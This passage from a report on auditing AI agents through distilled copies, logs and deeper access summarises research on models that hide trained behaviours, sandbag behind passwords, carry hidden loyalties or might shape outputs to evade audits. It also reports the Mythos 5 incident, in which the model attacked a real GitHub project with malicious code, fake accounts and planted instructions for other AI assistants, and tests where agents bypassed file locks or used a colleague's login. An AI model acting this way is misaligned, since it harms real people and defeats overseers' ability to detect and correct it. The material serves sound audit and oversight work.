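A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on the same data confessed only 18% of the time under the most demanding prompt. The teachers themselves confessed 22% of the time, so an auditor would have done better to question them directly. This student was smaller than the teachers and also started from different weights, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. But a 70-billion-parameter student that shared the teachers' pretrained weights, though not their later training, reached 63%, almost the same as the 65% in the main experiment. Prasanna and colleagues conclude that the shared starting point matters most.

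The method also did badly with teachers that had learned secrecy through KTO. These teachers confessed 0.3% of the time, and their students did so 7% of the time. Four behaviours accounted for most of the increase, led by seeking an emotional bond at 38%.

Prasanna and colleagues offer two explanations. KTO may have made secrecy so prominent in the teachers that it passed to the students as fast as the behaviour did. Or it may have left the teachers with little awareness of their own behaviour, so that the students acquired the behaviour without being able to describe it. They favour the second explanation. A tool that translates a model's internal activations into text named the behaviour in 32% to 41% of tests on the original 14 teachers, but in only 5% to 6% of tests on the KTO teachers. The KTO teachers also behaved strangely on ordinary prompts. When asked to improve a sentence about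 restaurant prices, one added advice about where the restaurant got its ingredients. But some of the KTO teachers' students also confessed more at first and less later, as the secrecy explanation predicts.

If awareness is what matters, asking a copy to confess will miss many faults. Prasanna and colleagues tried and failed to pass on a backdoor through data in which its trigger never appeared. They also left out the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, because Sheshadri and colleagues had found that most of these didn't reliably confess even before being trained to keep it secret. A refund agent that started opening other customers' files because it helped to close cases faster might also have the habit without any description of it to pass on, so an auditor should watch what the copy does with customer files as well as question it.

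After these failures, Prasanna and colleagues narrowed their proposal. They now suggest distilling a suspect model into its own earlier version, from before its reinforcement learning, rather than into any trusted weaker model. The earlier version has nearly the same weights, and there is evidence that models' awareness of being evaluated grows during reinforcement learning. But normally only the developer has that version, and the earlier version of a very capable model may already be able to evade audits.

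The experiments also leave the central argument untested. The AuditBench models concealed their behaviour out of trained habit, not because they could recognise an audit and plan around it. The results show that a copy can pick up a hidden behaviour faster than the habit of hiding it, but skilled concealment might transfer to a copy more fully than that habit did, or less fully.

### A copy too small to keep the disguise

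An auditor can also make a copy reveal more by limiting what it can learn. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) studied models that name a particular favourite when asked about it and otherwise seem normal. One version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model preferred owls and another preferred Fanta. Each acquired its preference through subliminal learning from a teacher model whose system prompt specified the preference.

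In this method, the auditor starts with the unmodified Llama model and freezes its weights. They add a *cartridge*, a short block of trainable numbers that acts like an invisible system prompt at every layer of the model. They train only the cartridge, to make the model's output probabilities match the suspect's on 5,000 ordinary instructions. They then audit the model with the cartridge attached.

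A small cartridge can't reproduce everything that distinguishes the suspect from the base model, so it learns the most consistent differences first. A planted preference pushes in the same direction on almost every prompt. The changes that hide it on unrelated prompts are more scattered, and the cartridge tends to lose them. Let b be the preference's average push towards owl-related words on unrelated prompts, m the push from all the other changes, and m′ the part of m that the copy keeps. Provided the copy keeps all of b, it amplifies the preference by a factor of

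(b + m′) / (b + m).

Suppose b is 1 and m is −0.8, so the suspect's net push is only 0.2. If the copy keeps a quarter of the disguise, m′ is −0.2, the copy's net push is 0.8, and the preference is four times as visible. A perfect copy keeps all of m, so the preference is no more visible than in the suspect. A cartridge that is too small also loses part of b, so some intermediate size should work best. Talaei and colleagues tried five sizes, from 4 to 64 token positions, and the preference was most visible at 16. They also found that the preference was concentrated in the eight largest components of the difference between the suspect and base models, which contained 86% of the signal for owls but only 51% of the total difference.

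Petri, an automated auditor that interviews a model, was used to measure detection. It was told to look for an unusual preference but not which one, and it ran 30 separate sessions per model. The table shows how often it named the right preference.

| Model under audit | Owls | Fanta |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 33% |
| Copy with a 16-position cartridge | 70% | 100% |
| Copy with a LoRA add-on | 10% | 47% |
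| Copy with all weights trained | 17% | 47% |

The larger copies had learned the preferences too. When asked directly about soft drinks, they named Fanta at least 70% of the time. But they had also learned to avoid mentioning it elsewhere, as the suspect did, so their greater fidelity made them less useful for revealing what the suspect concealed. Conversely, a copy deliberately made to exaggerate a tendency can't be used to measure how often the original acts on it.

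Size probably doesn't fully explain the cartridge's advantage. Talaei and colleagues tried LoRA add-ons of nine sizes for the Fanta model, and detection stayed between 33% and 47% even with the smallest. They attribute the cartridge's advantage to having planted the preference with a system prompt, because a long enough cartridge can reproduce a system prompt's effect exactly. They expect weaker results for backdoors and other behaviours that spread across many small changes.

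Within those limits, the effect survived further training in mathematics, after which Petri still found the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions. The effect was smaller in a Qwen model, where detection rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because Talaei and colleagues report no audits of copies made from a model without a planted preference. In about a quarter of sessions, the automated auditor reported a preference for nuclear energy that had not been planted.

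Kane and colleagues found that limited training capacity can also expose a hidden behaviour in the original. They trained a small part of a suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour and measured how readily it learned. A model that already has the hidden behaviour needs fewer trainable parameters to show it openly. They taught a Qwen model to claim that it had run code, and with only 5% of its add-on's parameters trainable, it scored 64% as high as it did with all of them. It scored zero on angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in that model. Training 10% to 20% of the parameters also clearly separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. These seven had been trained with example conversations and KTO, and were the hardest kind to audit. But the auditor has to guess roughly which behaviour to test for, and needs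 permission to train the original.

### What carries over to logs alone

The main results for both distillation methods depend on three things an auditor with only logs may lack: the original's output probabilities, its base model, and the freedom to choose its prompts. The probabilities are the least likely to be in a log, and an auditor who had them might not need a copy. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models' probabilities directly and finds words related to a hidden training objective, even on unrelated text.

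Prasanna and colleagues ran one experiment on text alone. They removed the answers that displayed the behaviour and stopped using probabilities, which could have leaked what they had removed. The students still learned to confess, so text can carry this kind of information, but they generally confessed less than students trained on probabilities. The drop was largest for behaviours that seldom appeared in the training answers, such as inventing citations, which an auditor is also least likely to find by reading the log. The students in this test also started from the teachers' own base model.

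When the copy and the original have different base models, whether a trait transfers depends on the trait and the training data. In another experiment, Prasanna and colleagues told a Qwen model to love a particular animal and removed every answer that mentioned it. A Llama student trained on the remaining chat and mathematics answers named that animal as its favourite 34% of the time, up from about 1%. Blank and colleagues found no such transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction, but they trained their students only on lists of numbers. A favourite animal is also much simpler than an AuditBench behaviour, and may transfer just because training makes one word more likely.

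In the same experiment, mathematics answers alone passed on little of the preference, perhaps because they leave the writer few choices. Refund conversations may be similarly restrictive, in which case the auditor should include the agent's more open-ended replies. The variety of the answers mattered even more. The 34% came from 16,000 different answers, each used once. When the student instead saw 1,000 answers 16 times each, the preference fell to 2%, although its mathematics was just as good. An auditor who trains repeatedly on a small selection of transcripts could therefore get a copy that does the job well but lacks the tendency they are looking for. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) similarly finds that more data can make hidden traits easier to recover.

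Rewriting the log can also destroy evidence. When the Llama model paraphrased each answer before training, the preference fell from 34% to 5%. But the paraphrases were often much shorter than the originals, and the student also lost much of its improvement in mathematics.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe a method that fits logs better, if the auditor knows and can run the original's base model. Instead of changing the model's weights, they search for the system prompt that would make the base model most likely to write the recorded text. Let x be a request, y the recorded reply, s a candidate prompt and s* the prompt that the original really had. Then the average loss is

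E[−ln p(y | x, s)] = constant + E[D(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))],

where D is the KL divergence. It is zero when s is the true prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for any other. With unlimited data and a perfect search, the auditor would recover the prompt exactly.

Hu and colleagues first train a block of numbers to act as the prompt, much like a cartridge. They then ask the model to repeat its system prompt in words. They build up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the recorded text. They tested this on 10,000 lists of numbers from a Qwen model whose prompt told it to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Of eight existing search methods, seven never found the right animal and one found it in 7 of 20 runs. The new method sometimes worked even when a student trained on the same lists had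 not picked up the preference.

This could help when a log omits the agent's standing instructions. If the refund agent is an ordinary commercial model with a private prompt that discourages payouts to certain customers, the transcripts might be enough to recover the gist of that prompt. Giving the base model the recovered prompt would then produce a copy whose instructions the auditor can read. But the theory assumes the prompt is the only difference between the original and its base model. The method was less reliable when Hu and colleagues created the preference by altering the model's activations instead of by prompting.

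### Originals that shape their own outputs

All these methods assume that the original's outputs accurately reflect what it is like. A provider can alter those outputs to stop competitors from copying its model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines a method called antidistillation sampling, which steers the original towards tokens that would make a typical student worse if it trained on them. At a setting that lowered the original's accuracy by about 20%, its students' accuracy fell by about 40%, to below what they had scored before distillation. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a copy that does the job worse than its base model did before training. The altered outputs often contain odd, recurring noise, which an auditor can look for in the transcripts.

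Other defences are harder to see. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes one that changes only the style of the original's answers, keeping them correct, and switches styles at random so that nobody can learn the pattern. It turns on when the provider detects suspicious requests. Logs give an auditor an advantage, because the logged requests came from ordinary customers and may never have triggered the defence. Sending thousands of test prompts to build a copy probably would trigger it.

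A deceptive original might also do this on its own initiative. Prasanna and colleagues point out that a model able to control the hidden content of its outputs could withhold the traces that would incriminate it. It could also use hidden messages to pass on the habit of concealment along with the harmful aim, making the student as hard to audit as its teacher. They didn't test either possibility or study reasoning models.

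A model that conceals harmful behavior has less opportunity to influence a copy through everyday transcripts than through training data it is asked to write, since everyday requests give no particular sign that it will be copied. But a model that always acts as if it might be copied could shape every answer to make the copy appear harmless. A copy that shows no harmful behavior would then be no evidence that the original is harmless.

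## When can a copy replace direct access to the model in an audit?

Whether a copy is enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. For a common behaviour, the auditor hardly needs one. If the refund agent mishandles 2% of claims, the auditor can estimate that rate to within about 0.12 percentage points from 50,000 transcripts, as long as someone can recognise a mishandled claim. If the mix of customers has since changed, the auditor can measure the rate for each kind of claim and reweight to match the new mix.

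Unequal treatment is harder to study. The log shows whether the agent refused more claims in Spanish than in English, but the two sets of claims may differ in other ways. To find out whether the language itself matters, an auditor with query access can send the agent 1,000 pairs of claims that differ only in language. If the answers differ in a tenth of the pairs, the test measures the gap in refusal rates to within about two percentage points. A copy can answer the same pairs, but any gap it shows might not exist in the agent.

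A copy can predict what the agent would do in a situation that the log doesn't contain. The prediction is more reliable if the situation resembles logged ones and calls for only one action, and if the copy has correctly predicted the agent's behavior on other held-out types of request. Such predictions may be enough to choose which 20 requests to put to the operator, but they aren't enough evidence to report, for example, that the agent pays claims for dead relatives.

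To check for a rare dangerous behaviour, the auditor needs some way to search the original, because neither a clean log nor a clean copy is strong enough evidence that the original lacks it.

An auditor who asks why the agent acted may want to know which input made the difference. The direct test is to change one input and run the original agent again, because a copy may have learned to rely on a by-product such as the case note. The auditor may instead want to know how the agent came to behave that way, which usually requires records of its training.

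| Audit question | What the log shows | What a copy adds | What needs more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a common behaviour occur? | The rate in the logged period | Almost nothing | The current rate, if the agent has changed |
| Does the agent treat groups differently? | The gap in recorded outcomes | A prediction of what changing only the group would do | Confirming it with matched requests |
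| What would the agent do in a new situation? | Nothing directly | A prediction, better for situations close to logged ones | Any firm finding |
| Does a rare dangerous behaviour exist? | Examples, or an upper limit on its rate | Leads to test; a clean result counts for little | A serious search, which may still miss it |
| Why did the agent act? | What it had observed, if recorded | Possible causes | Rerunning it with one input changed; training records to explain the habit |

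### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query the model has to guess which inputs to try, even with unlimited queries. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input most increase the chance of a failure. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activations directly, which exposes some failures that ordinary inputs almost never trigger. Training the model further can bring out harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove.

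Deeper access also lets an auditor test the parts of a system separately. Suppose a filter blocks the refund agent's improper payments. If the transcripts record only what happened after filtering, a copy will learn the combined behaviour of the agent and the filter. The auditor then can't tell whether the agent rarely attempts improper payments or the filter is blocking them, which matters if the retailer replaces the filter.

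An auditor has the copy's weights, so they can run all of these searches on it. Weaknesses found in a copy often carry over to the original, but not reliably enough to report as findings until someone has tested them on the original.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results, none of which a copy can supply. An auditor who learns that the developer relied on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, for example, knows which biases to look for.

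Companies worry that deeper access could leak their trade secrets, or leak a model that others could misuse. Google also told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the security risk seriously. They propose three kinds of safeguard:

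- An interface could let auditors run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the weights.
- Auditors could work at a secure site on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- Contracts and professional rules could punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

The interface is the hardest of these to design. Withholding the weights isn't enough, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some other internal quantities. Secure sites are more flexible but require auditors to travel. Casper and colleagues also point out that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

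In one proposed scheme, auditors get full access to mock versions of the model and data, develop their tests on those, and then submit the tests for the company to run on the real model and data. A copy trained on logs could serve as the mock model. The auditor could use it to debug the tests and drop uninformative ones, so the company would have to run only the rest. The auditor should still submit some tests chosen without the copy.

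### What auditors found with different access

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. This supports the case for deeper access, but the experiment was small, with one model and four teams, and it can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

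Auditors did worse in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

The auditing team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that hid their abilities and wrongly accusing all three honest ones of doing so. In a second phase, with up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they caught the one they had missed, but still got only two of the five right.

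Training was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding it. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues tested too few models to estimate how often each method works, and they warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to restore than ones a model hides for its own reasons.

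An auditor with only a copy couldn't have used this method. The models that were hardest to catch had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. A copy trained on their test transcripts would learn to give the same weak answers, and training the copy further would test only the copy's own base model.

But access to a model's internals hasn't always helped. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated auditor ordinary chat access to their 56 models and added one tool at a time. The table shows how often it identified the hidden behaviour with some of these tools. In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor.

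| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message instead of an answer | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model, but they require control over its input format that an ordinary chat window may not offer. Tools that used the model's internals helped on the easiest group of models, where five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The automated auditor ignored or misread good evidence from some tools, so a better auditor might get more out of them.

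Query access can also fail completely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five standard techniques never detected a hidden loyalty unless the auditors knew whom the model served. The strongest argument for direct access is therefore that it lets an auditor run and train the original, not that current tools for reading its internals work well.

### Replaying an incident with the original

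In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, the model attacked a real project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code, set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team investigated after noticing unusual data leaving its research systems. Anthropic said the attack on the project failed.

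The transcript showed what Mythos 5 had done, and that it had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. But one transcript can't show whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this for AISI by running the model again:

1. They took the transcript up to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They condensed it into a summary, as agents on long tasks do when the record of their work gets too long.
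2. They edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model invented the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summaries and asked whether the attack was within the rules and would harm a real person.

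After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still went ahead. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%). The direct order greatly reduced attacks but did not reliably prevent them, while facts about the victim had no visible effect.

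A copy trained on the original transcript couldn't have shown this, because the edits aren't in the log. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. An auditor using one of those three as a stand-in could have dismissed the attack as a fluke.

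The replay also showed that six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the wording of the question. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues could also read the models' full reasoning, which a log may omit. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but any human developer who uses such an assistant might have that file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported continuing the attack, and they conclude that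 the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning".

Even with this much access, the researchers could not confirm their suspicion that training favoured completing tasks too strongly, because they lacked the necessary information about training. They also had to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it too often suspected that its surroundings were simulated.

A similar problem affected their larger test, which used 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. But the later Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or just better at recognising tests. A copy trained on everyday logs might be less suspicious, but its good behaviour wouldn't show which explanation was right either.

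### Other ways to use the same logs

Before training a copy, an auditor can search the transcripts. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the open internet during security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those transcripts and found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

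The original agent actually committed any misbehaviour found this way, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether only a copy would do it. But a search can miss misbehaviour that the auditor hasn't described, and the agent's own explanations can mislead a model that judges transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of these four incidents, because Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. An auditor should therefore have the judging model assess the actions both with and without the reasoning.

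Rereading every transcript for each new question takes a lot of compute. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a way to read each transcript only once. Before anyone had chosen the rules to check, a model with 12 billion parameters condensed each transcript into a factual account of what the agent did. The same model later checked each rule using only that account. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model rates a transcript that breaks the rule as more suspicious than one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

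On eight sets of rules, the short accounts worked at least as well as the full records, and clearly better on four. For a rule against emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, accuracy rose from 0.591 with the full records to 0.840 with the short accounts. Checking eight rules on one long record took at most about 50,000 tokens, including those used to write the account, compared with 240,000 for rereading the record for each rule. Checking a single rule takes slightly more tokens with an account, so the saving starts with the second rule.

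The short accounts failed on some questions that matter to an audit. They lost details from messages and long tool outputs, and sometimes didn't record who had taken an action. The refund auditor could use them to check whether the agent paid anyone twice, but should keep the full transcripts to check whether it misled a customer. The short accounts would also make poor training data for a copy, because they omit much of what the agent saw and wrote.

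An auditor who can question the original model might use its old transcripts to plan the questions rather than to build a copy. *Audit tools of the trade* tested this by giving automated auditors records of a model's behaviour on a related benchmark. The auditors then drew out much more cheating on impossible coding tasks, and in one case the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a 10-point scale. But most of the increase also appeared when the auditors received only the benchmark's abstract, so most of the benefit came from having the behaviour described. The transcripts had no consistent effect on the two other behaviours tested.

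Continuing recorded sessions is the method closest to what an auditor would do with a copy. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* took 100 real coding sessions, cut each at a suitable point and had three current models continue them in three scenarios. In one, the user asked questions but never requested a change. In another, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was accessible. In the third, the file the agent had to edit was locked. The table shows in how many of 100 sessions the models overstepped.

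| Scenario | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Changed files although the user only asked questions | 6 to 31 |
| Used a colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
| Got around the lock on a file | 87 to 94 |

The models might have mistaken the lock for a fault that needed fixing, so the researchers repeated the third scenario with a written rule against editing locked files. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped getting around the lock completely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions. The refund auditor would like to ask this kind of what-if question, which the researchers answered by running the actual models.

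The recorded beginnings also made the tests more realistic. When a judge compared the continued sessions with other real sessions, it picked the continued ones as more realistic 42% of the time. The original sessions they came from won 43% of their comparisons, and scenarios that an automated auditor had invented from scratch won 29%. No model said outright that it was being tested, although five of the 900 continuations contained some suspicion.

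The method has a weakness similar to a copy's. All the recorded sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code, but none of the three models was a Claude model. Each had to continue work that another agent had begun, and might have behaved differently if it had done the earlier steps itself. An auditor who can run the original agent on its own logs avoids this problem. If the operator allows only a few such runs, the auditor can use a copy to help choose them.

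### Whether the auditor can trust the logs

A company under audit usually chooses which transcripts to hand over. Suppose the refund agent mishandled 1,000 of 50,000 claims, and the company withholds the transcripts for 500 of the mishandled claims, saying they are still under investigation. The error rate in the remaining transcripts is about 1% instead of 2%. A copy trained on them will learn the lower rate and pass every held-out test, because the held-out transcripts come from the same selection.

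The auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the log with records that the company didn't prepare for the audit. The number and total value of refunds in the transcripts should match the retailer's bank statements. Conversation numbers should run without breaks. The auditor can also ask a random sample of customers for their own copies of their conversations. If the auditor collects 300 conversations this way and all of them appear unaltered in the log, then probably no more than about 1% of all conversations are missing or changed, provided that the customers who respond are typical.

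Removing private details can also remove the reasons for the agent's decisions. If the company replaces every sum of money with the same placeholder, a copy can't learn that the agent passes large claims to a human. Giving each person one invented name throughout a conversation does less damage than deleting names, because the copy can still tell who is speaking about whom. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on unredacted transcripts, which their agreement with Anthropic allowed a few researchers at each organisation to analyse, while a larger group worked from redacted ones. Other auditors could ask for a similar arrangement and train the copy inside a restricted environment.

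Someone may also alter a log after it is written. A common protection gives each record a short code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code, so changing or deleting one record makes every later code wrong. This helps only if an outsider already holds a recent code, since otherwise the company could recalculate them all. The codes also can't reveal events that nobody recorded, or records that were false when written, so the software that runs the agent should write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

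Agents can affect one another in ways that a single log doesn't show. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes another AISI run in which a Mythos 5 agent published its own GitHub login so that other agents taking the same test could use it, and later left instructions on how they should coordinate. The log of an agent that found the login wouldn't show why it was there. An auditor who trained a copy on that log alone might wrongly conclude that the agent could have managed without help.

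Even a perfect log records only the agent's past behavior. If the provider has since updated the model, the auditor should report the dates the findings cover and not present the findings as facts about the current agent. An auditor with a little query access can send the current agent a few hundred logged requests and compare its decisions with those in the log. A clear change in the refund rate means the copy is out of date. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence that the copy is still accurate, because an update may affect only requests that aren't in the sample.

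### Law and permission

Most companies that sell access to language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid customers to train competing models on the output. An auditor could argue that a copy built only for an audit isn't a competing model, but the wording of the bans varies and the argument might fail. The retailer could also break its contract with the provider by supplying transcripts for this purpose. Getting written permission from both the retailer and the provider is safer.

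Providers have good reason to be wary of distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. An auditor who sends a provider thousands of varied prompts can look much like a distiller, and may lose the account partway through the audit. Using existing logs avoids that problem, though the contract terms still apply.

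*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith or suspend their accounts. Such promises would mainly help auditors who query a model, and a promise that covers testing might not cover training a copy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks. It found that most of the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their platforms, not from that law.

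Customers' privacy also limits what an auditor can do with a copy. Refund transcripts contain names and addresses, and sometimes details of an illness or a death. Under the EU's data protection law, the auditor needs a legal basis for using this data and should use no more than the audit requires. The copy can also memorise parts of the transcripts it was trained on. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. So the auditor may have to guard the copy as carefully as the transcripts, which makes it harder to let other researchers use it.

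Regulators can demand access that a private auditor has to negotiate. The EU's AI Act gives national authorities full access to the documentation, training data and test data of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, where they need it to do their work. They can also demand the source code if they need it to check that a system complies and other methods have proved insufficient. Companies that provide or use such systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The high-risk rules probably don't cover a shop's refund agent. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them.

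The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which would cover the model behind the refund agent. The Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can use this power when the provider's documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate large-scale risks. These powers are enforceable from August 2026. But they concern the underlying model, and the refund agent's behaviour also depends on the retailer's private instructions and the tools the retailer connected. The transcripts might show a fault caused by those instructions that an evaluation of the model alone could miss.
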